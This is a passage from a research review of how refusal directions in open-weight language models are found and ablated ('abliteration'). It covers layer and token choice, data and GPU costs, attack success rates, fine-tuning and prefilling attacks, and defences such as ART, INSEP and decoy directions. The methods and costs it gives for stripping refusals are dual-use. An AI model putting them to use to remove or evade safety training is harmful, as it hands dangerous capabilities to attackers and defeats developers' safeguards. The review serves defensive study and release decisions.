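The main evidence for a single refusal direction comes from Arditi and colleagues, who found that removing one direction mostly stopped refusals in 13 chat models and that adding it caused them. The similar trade-offs in Joad and colleagues' steering experiments also support it, as does their analysis with sparse autoencoders. For each category, they listed the 1,000 learned features that best distinguished refused from answered requests, and about 880 features appeared on all eleven lists. However, most categories shared a pool of harmless requests, which would make the lists more alike.

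The evidence for several directions comes from experiments that remove them. Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, represented the activations from 4,000 harmful prompts with 16 points instead of one average. They subtracted the average activation for 6,000 harmless prompts from each point to get 16 candidate directions, then searched for the best combination of two to seven. On all eight models, removing the combination gave a higher attack success rate on HarmBench than removing the single direction. The rate was 96 percent with several directions and 39 percent with one in Gemma 2 9B, and 88 and 15 percent in Llama 3 8B.

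Winninger found a similar gap in larger models. Removing the difference-of-means direction gave an attack success rate of only 7 percent in Qwen 3 8B and 6 percent in the 14B version. With a method that finds several directions, removing five raised the rate to 73 percent in the 8B model but only 19 percent in the 14B model, so adding directions doesn't always solve the problem. Removing up to ten random directions changed nothing in either model, so the gain didn't come from general damage to the model.

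The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because most of the steering evidence for one direction comes from adding it. Extra strength can make up for poor alignment when adding a direction, but not when ablating it. This could explain why Joad and colleagues found that eleven quite different directions in Gemma could all cause refusal, while hardly any of them could remove it.

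It is less clear whether the extra directions represent different parts of refusal or make up for a poor first estimate. Piras and colleagues compared their combinations with a single direction from their own 10,000 prompts. Arditi and colleagues tested three of the same models on the same 159 HarmBench requests, also with the default system prompt:

| Model | One direction, 256 prompts (Arditi) | One direction, 10,000 prompts (Piras) | Best combination (Piras) |
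|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 0.0% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 81.1% | 88.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% | 91.8% |

Using about forty times as many prompts improved the single direction by 2 points in one model and made it worse in the other two. Piras and colleagues say they couldn't reproduce the 22.6 percent for Llama-2 7B, so differences in the procedure may matter as much as the prompts. The combinations beat both versions of the single direction, but they benefited from a search with up to 512 trials on separate harmful requests, while the single direction had no comparable search.

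Researchers also mean different things by "several" refusal directions. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) describe a cone of refusal directions built from perpendicular ones. Piras and colleagues found directions that are moderately or strongly aligned with one another, as if they described slightly different versions of one thing. Joad and colleagues found separate directions for separate kinds of refusal, some of which have little to do with safety and so hardly matter to someone who wants harmful answers. After they ablated a direction derived from safety refusals, the three models still declined between 11 and 49 percent of the impossible, incomplete or unanswerable requests, depending on the model and the kind of request.

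The number of examples needed depends on whether one direction controls refusal. If it does, the researcher needs only enough examples to average out the noise, perhaps one or two dozen of each kind if Joad and colleagues' figures for Gemma are typical. Adding more would soon stop helping.

If different kinds of harmful request have their own directions, the number of examples needed in a random sample depends on the rarest kind. For example, if 13 examples are enough for each direction and one kind makes up 5 percent of a collection, a random sample would need about 260 requests to include 13 of that kind. Choosing requests deliberately would take far fewer. Winninger's results suggest that larger models may need more directions, but they cover only four sizes of one model family, which is too few to establish a trend.

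If the directions are close variants that only a search can distinguish, the search may use most of the data, as it did with Young's automated tool. The number of contrastive examples would then be a poor measure of how much data the method needed.

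## Which layers and token positions carry the signal

A set of contrastive examples yields a separate candidate vector for each combination of layer and token position. Many of these vectors steer badly no matter how many examples are used, so the researcher also needs data to pick one.

### After the request, before the reply

Requests end in different words, and the activation at the last word depends heavily on that word. The template tokens that follow are the same for every request. Before the first layer, a token's activation is just its embedding, so the harmful and harmless averages at those tokens are identical. Only attention moves information between tokens, so any difference that appears at a template token in later layers must have come from the request.

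Information about the instruction therefore reaches the post-instruction tokens only through attention. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) records activations at these tokens for this reason, and because the model is preparing the first word of its reply there. Some irrelevant differences between the two sets of examples still end up in the average, including differences in topic, because the model uses the topic to write its reply.

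The choice between refusing and answering already shows up at the last template token, where the model assigns probabilities to the first word of its reply. Arditi and colleagues found that Gemma 2B's refusals generally begin with "I", and that the probability of this token separated harmful requests from harmless ones.

They also traced how the signal reaches the last token in Qwen 1.8B, which has 24 layers. They ranked the attention heads by how much each wrote along the refusal direction at that token. The top eight were all between about 40 and 60 percent of the way through the model, and they attended mainly to the request. When the researchers appended an adversarial suffix, a string of text optimised to get past refusal, these heads shifted their attention to the suffix and wrote much less along the refusal direction. The activations at the last token also came to resemble those for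 harmless requests. A random suffix of the same length had little effect. This is direct evidence that attention carries the refusal signal from the request to the last token, but it comes from one small model and one suffix.

The best token position to record from varies between models. According to a footnote in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the last token works well for most models, but other template tokens work better for some. In the later paper, the search chose the last token for nine of the 13 models and an earlier template token for the other four. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) ran the same kind of search on three newer models. The best vector came from the last token in one, the fourth from the end in another and the eighth from the end in the third. Differences between templates could explain some of this variation,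 since the last token may be a line break in one model and a role name in another.

The signal at the last token also depends on the kind of reply the prompt asks for. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge and removed the answer options to make open questions. Llama-3.1-8B refused many of the open versions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones. For questions it usually refused when open, the open versions' activations had a cosine of about 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction, compared with about 0.035 for the multiple-choice versions and 0.03 for a harmless control. In Qwen3-8B the difference was much weaker and noisier.

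Epifantsev and colleagues then disabled the ten attention heads in Llama that most strongly promoted an answer letter. The probability of the model's usual first refusal word rose from under 1 percent to about 5 percent, while disabling random heads in the same layers changed little. Choosing a letter seems to compete with refusing, which may be why the vector that Panickssery and colleagues built from multiple-choice pairs changed refusal in multiple-choice questions but not in long answers, a difference noted by Arditi and colleagues.

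### From wording to decision to word

A common account is that early layers represent wording, middle layers represent more abstract properties such as harmfulness, and late layers represent the next word. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* calls a version of this account a "rough mental model". The account is based partly on measurements and partly on interpretation.

Early layers are the least tested for refusal. By design, the first layer receives only embeddings. How quickly the next few layers begin to represent more than wording is open to interpretation and probably varies between models.

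The evidence for the middle layers is better. As described earlier, the first principal component separates harmful from harmless activations from the middle layers on. Epifantsev and colleagues used the tuned lens, which trains a small map for each layer to translate an activation into the next word the model would predict from it. On open questions, the probability of a refusal's first word began to rise about a third of the way through both of their models and grew gradually from there. It rose further for questions the model usually refused.

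*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted attention weights, MLP weights and ranges of consecutive layers between matched pairs of base and safety-trained models, and traced refusal mainly to MLPs and to blocks in the middle of the network. These transplants show which weights safety training changed, while Arditi and colleagues' analysis of attention heads in Qwen shows what writes the signal at the last token. The two findings are compatible if heads that existed before safety training carry a signal that retrained MLPs produce.

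The middle layers may also contain two signals in sequence, one for harm and one for refusal. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) plotted activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones that the model wrongly refuses. The two groups were distinguishable at certain intermediate layers and overlapped more in later ones. One reading is that the model first represents how harmful a request is and later only that it will refuse. The evidence is visual, and a two-dimensional plot of activations with thousands of dimensions can hide a separation that still exists. Young cites Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately.

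*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) directly supports the account for the late layers. It translated each layer's activations into predicted words and found refusal words such as "sorry" in the later layers of a safety-trained model. After the model was fine-tuned on harmful data, the same layers predicted words of agreement and code instead.

A vector derived from late layers may largely encode the word "I". Removing that direction would stop the model from writing "I" even if it still refused, and the refusal count would fall because the usual refusal phrases were missing. Arditi and colleagues therefore rejected every candidate from the last fifth of the layers.

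The layers where harmful and harmless activations look most different aren't necessarily the best for steering. Siu and colleagues measured the cosine between the average harmful and harmless activations at each layer. Many of their best steering vectors came from layers where this cosine was extremely high, meaning the two averages pointed in almost the same direction. This is possible because all activations at a layer share a large common part, which subtraction removes. The remaining difference may be small compared with the averages and still control refusal.

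### Finding the best of 160 candidates

Each run supplies activations for every layer and token position at once, so Arditi and colleagues needed only 256 runs to compute the averages for every candidate vector. Testing the candidates takes far more runs, because each of the three tests described earlier (for suppressing refusal, causing it and leaving harmless requests alone) needs 32 runs per candidate. For the earlier example of 160 candidates, that makes 15,360 runs, 60 times as many as the averages took.

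These runs are short because the scores use only the probabilities for the first word of the reply. The refusal score is the log-odds that the reply opens with a typical refusal word, so it is positive when refusal openings are more likely than all others combined. Among the candidates that pass the other tests, the selected candidate lowers this score most on harmful requests.

Measuring first-word probabilities gets more information from each request than counting refusals, but it ignores everything after the first word. The side-effect test also looks only at the first word. Young applied a cap on changes in first-word predictions to a large set of edited models and found that it didn't reliably limit the loss of capability.

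Across the 13 models, the best vector came from a layer between 26 and 78 percent of the way through the model, with a median of 56 percent. Model size doesn't explain the differences. In the Llama-2 family, the chosen depth was 44 percent for the 7B model, 65 percent for the 13B model and 26 percent for the 70B model. The results include only the best layer for each model, so some of this spread could be chance if many layers work about equally well.

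A small validation set gives chance more influence over which candidate a researcher chooses. Suppose one candidate truly leaves the model refusing 10 percent of harmful requests, while 30 others leave it refusing 30 percent. If the researcher tests them all on eight requests and the candidates' errors are independent, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one of the 30 poorer candidates produces no refusals. The good candidate has only a 43 percent chance of producing none, so the researcher will often choose a poor one. With 32 requests, the good candidate will produce about three refusals, and the chance that any of the others produces three or fewer falls to 15 percent.

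In practice the errors aren't independent, because neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream and so have similar vectors, and because every candidate is tested on the same validation requests. This reduces the number of separate chances for a candidate to score well by luck. But a validation set that leans towards one topic would still favour a site where the model recognises that topic.

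The thresholds can matter as much as the ranking. When added to harmless requests, a candidate vector had to produce an average refusal score above zero. The selected vector scored 7.7 for Llama-3 8B but only 0.13 for Llama-3 70B. A different set of 32 harmless requests might have excluded the 70B vector and moved the chosen site to another layer.

A researcher who derives a vector from very few examples still has to do the same search for a layer and token position, and the validation requests used in that search count among the hidden examples described earlier. Copying the layer and position from another model would avoid the need for those requests, but the Llama-2 results show that the best choices can be far apart even for two closely related models.

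### Choosing without refusal phrases

The search above depends on knowing how a model begins its refusals, and the first word can mislead. Siu and colleagues point out that "I" can open a refusal or an offer to help. Their method, COSMIC, compares activations instead:

1. Measure how similar the average harmful and harmless activations are at each layer, and keep the tenth of the layers where they are least similar.
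2. For each candidate vector, add it on harmless requests and ablate it on harmful ones, and record the average activations at those layers.
3. Choose the candidate that makes the steered harmless activations most similar to ordinary harmful ones, and the steered harmful activations most similar to ordinary harmless ones.

COSMIC looks for a vector that makes the model represent harmful requests like harmless ones, and vice versa, whatever the model outputs. It uses the output only to reject candidates that change first-word predictions on harmless requests too much. It also excludes the last fifth of the layers.

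Siu and colleagues found that their score can be misleading at the last template token. In Llama 3.1 70B, the scores of the four earlier positions peaked between about 31 and 44 percent of the way through the model, while the last token's score rose sharply after that. They suggest that the last token is so close to the start of the reply that changing it alters the activations they measure without changing whether the model refuses. COSMIC therefore discards last-token candidates from layers later than those where the other positions typically peak.

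On eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the vectors COSMIC chose steered about as well as those from the phrase-based search, though sometimes worse. On the seven models where both methods found a vector for ablation, their chosen layers were the same or one apart, but their token positions matched on only four. Because the two methods measure success very differently, the agreement on layers suggests that the useful depth is a property of the model, while the exact template token seems to matter less. The methods aren't fully independent, though, since they use the same kind of candidates and share two filters.

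COSMIC failed on the eighth model, Gemma 2 27B, where the phrase-based search found no acceptable candidate. It chose a vector from the first layer, and ablating that vector gave an attack success rate of zero. If the vector came from the layer's input, it should contain nothing about the request, for the reason given at the start of this section. The harmful and harmless averages in this model were unusually similar throughout, so a vector that does nothing would score well on similarity. It would also pass the side-effect test because it has no side effects. A method that always returns its best candidate can return a useless one, so its result has to be tested on actual replies.

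In another experiment, a system prompt told the models to refuse everything. A phrase-based search can't work here because the number of refusals doesn't vary between candidates. When the prompt applied only to the validation requests, COSMIC chose the same layer and position as before in 10 of 12 cases.

Applying the prompt to the requests used to compute the averages as well had opposite effects in the two models. The attack success rate from ablation fell by about 70 points in Qwen2.5 72B, to 17 percent, but rose by about 20 points in Llama 3.1 8B, to 84 percent. The models refused both groups of requests, so the difference of means could reflect differences between the requests but not the decision to refuse. The harmfulness of the requests was apparently enough to find a direction that controls refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, but not in Qwen2.5 72B. So the same procedure at the same kind of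 token can capture a different mixture of harmfulness and refusal in different models.

### Using a direction at other layers

Arditi and colleagues take a direction from one layer and ablate it at every layer. This can work only if the direction means roughly the same thing over a range of layers, and their results suggest that it does.

There is reason to expect an added vector to have less effect away from the layer it came from. If it is added earlier, the layers in between may transform or cancel it, and if it is added later, fewer layers remain to use it. Cheng and colleagues describe steering as most effective in middle layers. However, none of the refusal studies discussed here reports how the effect declines with distance from the source layer, so the expectation rests mostly on reasoning and common practice.

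To study how a refusal vector affects the model after it is added, Cheng and colleagues treated the later layers as a network of connections between attention parts, MLPs and the output, and estimated how much each connection contributed to the steered reply. About 10 percent of the connections reproduced 85 percent of the effect. Freezing all attention scores, so that each token kept attending to the same tokens, reduced the effect by only 8.8 percent. An added vector therefore seems to work mainly by changing what attention carries between tokens, whereas the adversarial suffix changed which tokens attention read from.

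Cheng and colleagues also trained vectors by two gradient-based methods at the same layer as the difference of means. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections they used overlapped by roughly 90 percent or more. So quite different vectors at the same layer can affect the output through largely the same connections. Cheng and colleagues used one layer per model, so they didn't test how much these connections change with depth.

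The recording point within a layer may also matter. Young cites a study in which a direction estimated from a layer's own output controlled refusal, while one estimated from the full residual stream did not at the same strength. The residual stream also includes the output of earlier layers, which may add differences unrelated to refusal.

### After further training

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can shift both the layer and the token position at which a search finds the refusal direction. The paper compared ways of restoring refusal in a Llama-2 7B chat model fine-tuned on medical data, including the original model's direction at its original layer and the fine-tuned model's direction at its new layer. It settled on the original direction at the new layer. The best layer for steering this model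 had moved, but the old direction remained usable. For a fine-tuned copy of a familiar model, contrastive examples may therefore be needed mostly to find the layer again.

Fine-tuning can also change the direction itself. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which describes refusal as a cone of several directions, found that ordinary fine-tuning shifted this cone most in the middle-to-late layers. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) distinguishes whether the fine-tuned model's direction still resembles the original from whether the new direction still controls refusal. A direction could rotate substantially and still control refusal, or stay almost unchanged while the model stops using it.

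Safety training can also move the signal. Young cites Lan and colleagues (2026), who trained a 7B model against adversarial prompts. Its refusal signal moved to an earlier layer but still occupied only a few dimensions. A researcher who tried the old layer without searching again might wrongly conclude that the training had removed the direction. This result comes from a single model, so it doesn't show how often safety training has that effect.

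## What the low data requirement means for the cost of attack

The measurements so far suggest that a shortage of data doesn't protect a model whose weights are public. The argument for this has three premises:

- A few dozen to a few hundred contrastive examples are enough to find a direction that controls refusal.
- Anyone can download suitable examples.
- Averaging the activations takes little computing power.

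If all three hold, an attacker who has the weights can get the necessary data with almost no money or effort. Other parts of the attack may still take money or effort, and what it achieves depends on the model.

### Few examples, and public ones

A few hundred examples were enough for most models researchers have tested, but Gemma 4 31B is an exception. In Young's automated search, most difference-of-means edits derived from 400 prompts of each kind left the model refusing at least 98 percent of the search prompts. The edits that brought refusals below that level changed the model's answers to harmless requests more than thirty times as much as the study allowed.

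Young also tested arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA), which adjusts each weight matrix until its outputs for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones, instead of estimating a direction. With the same 800 prompts, ARA cut the refusal rate on new harmful requests from 89.3 to 0.6 percent. The prompts therefore contained enough information to remove refusal, but the averaging method failed to extract it. Young didn't establish why. More examples probably wouldn't have helped the averaging method, since 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts are already more than most studies use.

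*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) uses 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts from the same two public collections that Young used. Taking the collections down would achieve little, because anyone could write 32 harmful requests in an afternoon.

Steering vectors derived from examples with no harmful requests can still weaken safety training. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, built vectors for three traits, including self-awareness and willingness to accept correction. Steering with these vectors raised the average success rate of jailbreak prompts from 24.5 to 35 percent in Qwen2.5 7B and from 1.5 to 12.5 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. The effect is much smaller than that of removing a refusal direction, and the attacker still needs a jailbreak prompt.

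### The costs that remain

Averaging needs one short run of the model per example. Searching for a good edit takes longer. In Young's tests on models with 22 to 32 billion parameters, a 100-trial search took a median of 18 minutes on one high-end GPU for direction-based methods and 81 minutes for ARA. At an assumed rental price of $4 an hour, these searches cost about $1.20 and $5.40.

The model has to fit in GPU memory, which is harder for the biggest models. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 64 gigabytes and fits on one GPU like Young's, which has 141 gigabytes of memory. A trillion-parameter model would need about 15 of them. But anyone who wants to run the model needs this hardware anyway, so editing it adds little to the cost.

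Choosing the edit matters more than collecting more examples. Kuo and colleagues tested 96 edits of a Llama 3.1 8B model, all derived from the same 256 prompts. The model had extra protection from SEAM, a defence that causes harmful fine-tuning to damage the model's general abilities. The table shows the attack success rate on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | One edit chosen at random | One edit chosen on validation requests | Any of the 96 edits |
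|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 4% | 58% | 73% |
| AdvBench | 4% | 84% | 96% |
| HarmBench | 5% | 8% | 93% |

Choosing edits by their results on validation requests raised the success rate from 4 percent to 58 percent on one benchmark and 84 percent on another, but hardly helped on HarmBench. With five edits chosen this way, the rate on HarmBench reached 90 percent, so a few more attempts can fix a failed search.

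The last column counts a request as answered if any of the 96 edits produced an answer that the judge labeled harmful. This overstates how often a single edited model gives harmful answers, and it also inflates the count through the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless answers and its errors were independent, a request with 96 harmless answers would have a 62 percent chance of being counted as answered. A real attacker would also have to find the useful answer among the 96.

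Evaluation is therefore a real burden, especially for novice attackers, who can easily check whether a model still refuses but lack the expertise to check whether its instructions would work. The edit also can't supply knowledge that the model doesn't have.

Once one person has edited a model and published the result, many attackers only need to download it. For nine of the ten original models in Young's study, other people had already published copies with refusal removed. Young tested eight such copies, and four refused less than the best edit from the study's own searches. Average capability scores changed by no more than about one point.

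None of this applies to a model that runs only on its developer's servers, unless an attacker first obtains the weights.

### Fine-tuning and prefilling

Fine-tuning also removes safeguards with few examples, and researchers knew this before they found refusal directions. In 2023, Qi and colleagues disabled the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on 10 harmful examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than 20 cents. The same year, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B on one GPU with a budget of under $200. These figures are out of date because models, prices and providers' checks have all changed. In 2026, Guo and colleagues published a paper on harmless examples titled *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*.

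Fine-tuning can therefore take fewer examples than the 32 to 400 of each kind in the refusal-direction studies. But each harmful fine-tuning example needs a harmful answer as well as a request, and the training has to compute gradients. When Arditi and colleagues proposed abliteration, they pointed out that it needs neither harmful answers nor gradients. Unlike abliteration, though, fine-tuning can teach a model things it didn't know, and it works on a closed model if the provider offers fine-tuning as a service.

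Kuo and colleagues compared fine-tuning and abliteration attacks on Llama 3.1 8B under several defences. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates fine-tuning attacks during training so that the model still refuses after such an attack. Their own method, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), does something similar for abliteration. The table shows attack success rates on BeaverTails.

| Defence | Fine-tuning | Abliteration |
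|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, since abliteration gets many attempts at each request. The TAR result is also uncertain, because another experiment in the same paper, on the same model and benchmark, gives 26 percent for abliteration instead of 83. The gap is clearer for ART, which lowered the success of abliteration by 34 points but did nothing against fine-tuning.

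The small number of contrastive examples needed matters less because fine-tuning also takes little data. If a defence forced attackers to use 10,000 examples to find a refusal direction, they could fine-tune the model on a few harmful examples instead. Attackers can remove safeguards with whichever method is easiest, so making one method harder protects the model only if the others are at least as hard.

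Prefilling needs no examples. Anyone who runs the model can write the first words of its reply so that it starts by agreeing, and the model continues the reply. Kuo and colleagues used one fixed opening for every request. It raised the success rate on BeaverTails from 16 to 37 percent in the 3B Llama model, but only from 13 to 20 percent in the 8B model. Prefilling an abliterated 3B model gave a success rate of 89 percent, compared with 59 percent for abliteration alone.

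### Whether newer models are harder to edit

If developers were getting better at protecting open-weight models, the same edit should leave more refusal in newer ones. The developer of ARA has claimed that this is true of direction-based edits. Young tested the claim on five pairs of older and newer releases, four of models with 22 to 32 billion parameters and one of smaller models.

Every edit came from the same 800 prompts and a search of 100 trials. A fixed rule chose the edit with the fewest refusals among those that hardly changed the first word of answers to harmless requests. WildGuard counted refusals on the 972 held-out harmful prompts. The direction-based methods were the difference of means, a variant that keeps the size of the weights constant, and a method that removes several directions. The small pair also had a fourth direction-based method.

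The table shows how many percentage points more the newer release refused than the older one. The third column averages the direction-based methods.

| Pair | Before editing | After direction-based edits | After ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
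| Mistral Small 2409 and 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

After direction-based edits, the newer releases kept between 1 point less and 37 points more refusal than the older ones. The average over the four larger pairs was 12.8 points more, with a 95 percent interval from −13.9 to +39.5. That interval is too wide to establish the direction of a trend, and four model families are a small sample.

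Some of the increases were there before anyone edited the models. The newer Qwen models already refused more harmful prompts than the older ones, and the gap was about the same size after direction-based editing. The newer Mistral model started 17.9 points higher than the older one and ended slightly lower, so in that sense it was easier to edit.

The Gemma result depends on the test prompts. Young compiled 200 of the 972 prompts from collections of requests for malicious code. On these, the newer Gemma kept 49.3 points more refusal after direction-based edits. On the 772 prompts from public benchmarks, it kept 6.8 points less. The average difference also includes the failed edit of Gemma 4 described above, and is −1.1 points without it.

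Only the OLMo increase was clearly larger than the variation between repeated searches, and that variation was estimated from the small pair. The increase also depended on the method, since ARA left slightly less refusal in the newer OLMo model than in the older one. A copy that someone else had edited and published refused only 0.7 percent of the prompts. "Harder to edit" in this study means harder within 100 trials and a strict limit on side effects, but an attacker can use more trials and accept more damage.

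Differences in architecture complicate the comparison further. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale the output of each attention layer and MLP before adding it to the residual stream, which puts back part of the direction that an edit has removed. When Young corrected one of the methods for the rescaling, refusal fell by another 19.9 points in Gemma 4 and 7.5 points in the newer OLMo, but Gemma 4 also lost 21.4 points on average across five capability tests. With the corrected method, the gap between the two OLMo models was still 57 points.

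A wider variety of refusals may be one reason for the OLMo result. Young cites Labunets (2026), who found in a 1B OLMo 2 model that training with more diverse refusal openings spread the refusal signal over more dimensions and made removing a single vector less effective. Young didn't measure this in the larger models. Every edit used the same 800 prompts, so the study also can't show whether newer models need more examples.

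### Defences that make refusal survive the edit

In the noise model, a defence makes the attacker collect more examples only if it raises ρ, by shrinking the signal or adding noise. Most published defences instead leave the direction easy to find and try to make removing it harmless.

ReFAT (Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to refuse even when its refusal direction is ablated. According to Young, it cut the success rate of ablation from 53 to 10 percent in Llama-3 8B. DeepRefusal (Xie and colleagues, 2025) ablates the direction at random during training so that the model learns to rebuild its refusal. Young reports that this cut attack success by about 95 percent.

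At each training step, ART estimates a refusal direction at every layer and edits the layer where the edit makes harmful answers most likely. It then adjusts the model to make these answers less likely after the edit. Kuo and colleagues report that ART lowered abliteration's success rate on BeaverTails from 93 to 49 percent in a 1B Gemma 3 model. The protected model also refused 11 percent of harmless requests, up from none.

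These gains may not carry over to other models. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) retrained six earlier defences on eight models and attacked each in five ways. The table gives some of their results for Qwen2.5 7B. A classifier scored how far the model complied with harmful requests, from 0 to 1. The coherence column gives the share of answers that were well-formed text.

| Defence | Harm after difference-of-means ablation | Harm after an automated search | Coherent answers |
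|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 99% |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.85 | 99% |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 | 98% |
| AMRA | 0.04 | 0.05 | 54% |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 100% |

ReFAT hardly helped here. ART did well against the kind of edit it had trained on but much worse against a search that tunes the edit. Brugere and colleagues, who designed INSEP, ran the older defences at their default settings, so the comparison probably favours INSEP. When they tuned the settings, the overall score of one older defence, representation rerouting, rose from 0.46 to 0.76, not far below INSEP's 0.86 without tuning.

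With ReFAT, DeepRefusal and ART, the average harmful activation still differs from the average harmless one, so an attacker needs no more examples than before to find that difference. But removing the difference has less effect, and more examples won't change that.

### Defences that move or spread the signal

A defence can also spread the refusal signal over many tokens, as extended refusal training does (Abu Shairah and colleagues, 2025). Young reports that refusal in models trained this way dropped by at most 10 percent after abliteration, compared with 70 to 80 percent in ordinary models. An attacker who records activations only at the last token before the reply would miss part of the signal. Recording them at more tokens takes more computation but no additional requests.

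If a defense moves the signal to another layer, as adversarial training did in the 7B model described earlier, the attacker has to search again but may not need new examples. Spreading the signal over several directions could raise the number of examples needed, but if a dozen or so are enough for each direction, the total would stay in the hundreds.

### Defences that corrupt the estimate

Defenses can also target the average that the attacker computes. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) introduces AMRA, which replaces the activations that trigger refusal with random substitutes and corrects the parts of the model that read them, so that normal behaviour stays the same. AMRA raised refusal after abliteration by only 2.16 points in Llama-3 8B. It raised refusal by 14.7 points in Gemma 2 9B, but reduced the model's usefulness more. AMRA has the lowest harm scores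 in the table above, but nearly half of the answers were incoherent, which a harm classifier counts as safe.

Decoy Direction Optimization (Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) adds a strong false signal that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests but is unrelated to refusal. The attacker removes this decoy, and the model still refuses. Young reports that the defense cut the success rate of an automated attack on Llama-3 8B from 88.7 to 18 percent. Like the confounds discussed earlier, the decoy is present in every pair, so using more pairs doesn't remove it from the derived vector.

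That makes a decoy very effective against averaging but not against other methods. A method that selects edits by whether the model stops refusing does not favour the decoy. Young suggests that such defences may become less useful as attackers turn to methods that don't estimate a direction.

INSEP comes closest to raising the number of examples needed. It fine-tunes the model to reduce what Brugere and colleagues call separability, measured along the difference of means:

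separability = (gap between the two averages)² / (variance of harmful + variance of harmless)

In the toy table at the start, the gap is 5 and the variances are 1.95 and 2.24, so the separability is 25/4.19, or about 6. If training shrank the gap to 0.5 and left the noise unchanged, the separability would fall to 0.06. ρ would be a hundred times as large, so an attacker who used to need 13 pairs would need about 1,300. Enough prompts would still be available, since one of the public collections that Brugere and colleagues tried for training has about 50,000 harmful prompts.

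But INSEP also trains the model to keep its original refusals and answers to harmless requests. If the gap between the averages nearly vanishes and the model still refuses, refusal must depend on something other than the average difference, and removing even a perfect estimate of that difference from unlimited examples would fail to stop it. None of the results above vary the attacker's sample size, so they don't show how much of INSEP's effect comes from noisier estimates and how much from this change in how refusal works.

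INSEP had the best average score of the seven defences on all eight models, on a measure that combines low harm with answer quality and general knowledge. However, the attackers' prompts overlapped heavily with INSEP's training prompts. Brugere and colleagues didn't test an attacker who optimises a new direction against the defended model, or one who fine-tunes it. They say INSEP makes attacks that estimate a direction harder, but don't claim it stops every attacker.

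*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) takes a different approach, in which the model still loses its refusals when someone edits it but then gives mostly false answers to hazardous requests. The attacker needs no more examples, but does need more expertise to tell which answers are true, which novices are least likely to have.

Training a model to detect steering doesn't protect it from being steered. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations, and the best detected 95.5 percent of vectors for new concepts. They then built a compliance vector from 50 contrastive pairs and added it to both the original Qwen2.5 32B and the version trained to detect steering. The trained version complied with harmful requests 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original at every strength they tried. Even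 without the vector, it complied with 23 percent of harmful requests, compared with 1 percent for the original, because the fine-tuning had unintentionally weakened its safety training.

### Consequences for releasing weights

This evidence may mean that safety training gives little protection once the weights are public. A developer has to choose a defence before release, while attackers can try any method afterwards, including ones invented later. Brugere and colleagues note that the provider of a hosted model can filter requests, limit how many a user sends, monitor use and withdraw access. A developer has none of these controls over a model that someone has downloaded.

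Licences don't prevent people from releasing edited models. Young withheld the edited copies of Gemma 2 27B because the model's terms forbid attempts to get around its safety filters, but other people had already published such copies.

On this reading, refusal training in an open-weight model mostly affects people who use the model as released. It is still useful because it covers ordinary users and the products that companies build on the model, but it shouldn't count for much in an estimate of what a determined attacker could do.

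The other reading is that a model that complies with a harmful request may not be able to carry it out well, so removing refusals cheaply need not add much harm. The studies of competence described earlier support this. Arditi and colleagues likewise judged in 2024 that a successful attack on the chat assistants of the time had modest consequences, but they warned that the harm could grow dramatically once models act on their own in the real world. The harm could grow even if the attack doesn't improve, because an edit that costs a few dollars gives access to whatever the model can do, and newer models can do more.

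The first reading is about how much work refusal training adds for an attacker, which is very little, and the second is about what the attacker gains, which depends on the model. A developer deciding whether to release weights therefore learns more from testing the model with its refusals removed than from measuring how often it refuses. If the model could give serious help with a dangerous task, its normal refusals are a weak reason to release it.

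Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust safety for open-weight models will require removing the harmful knowledge itself. That would protect against all the attacks in this section except fine-tuning that teaches the knowledge again. But removing knowledge without damaging the rest of the model is hard. Even TAR, which is meant only to make refusal permanent, cut the 8B Llama model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68 to 47.4 percent.
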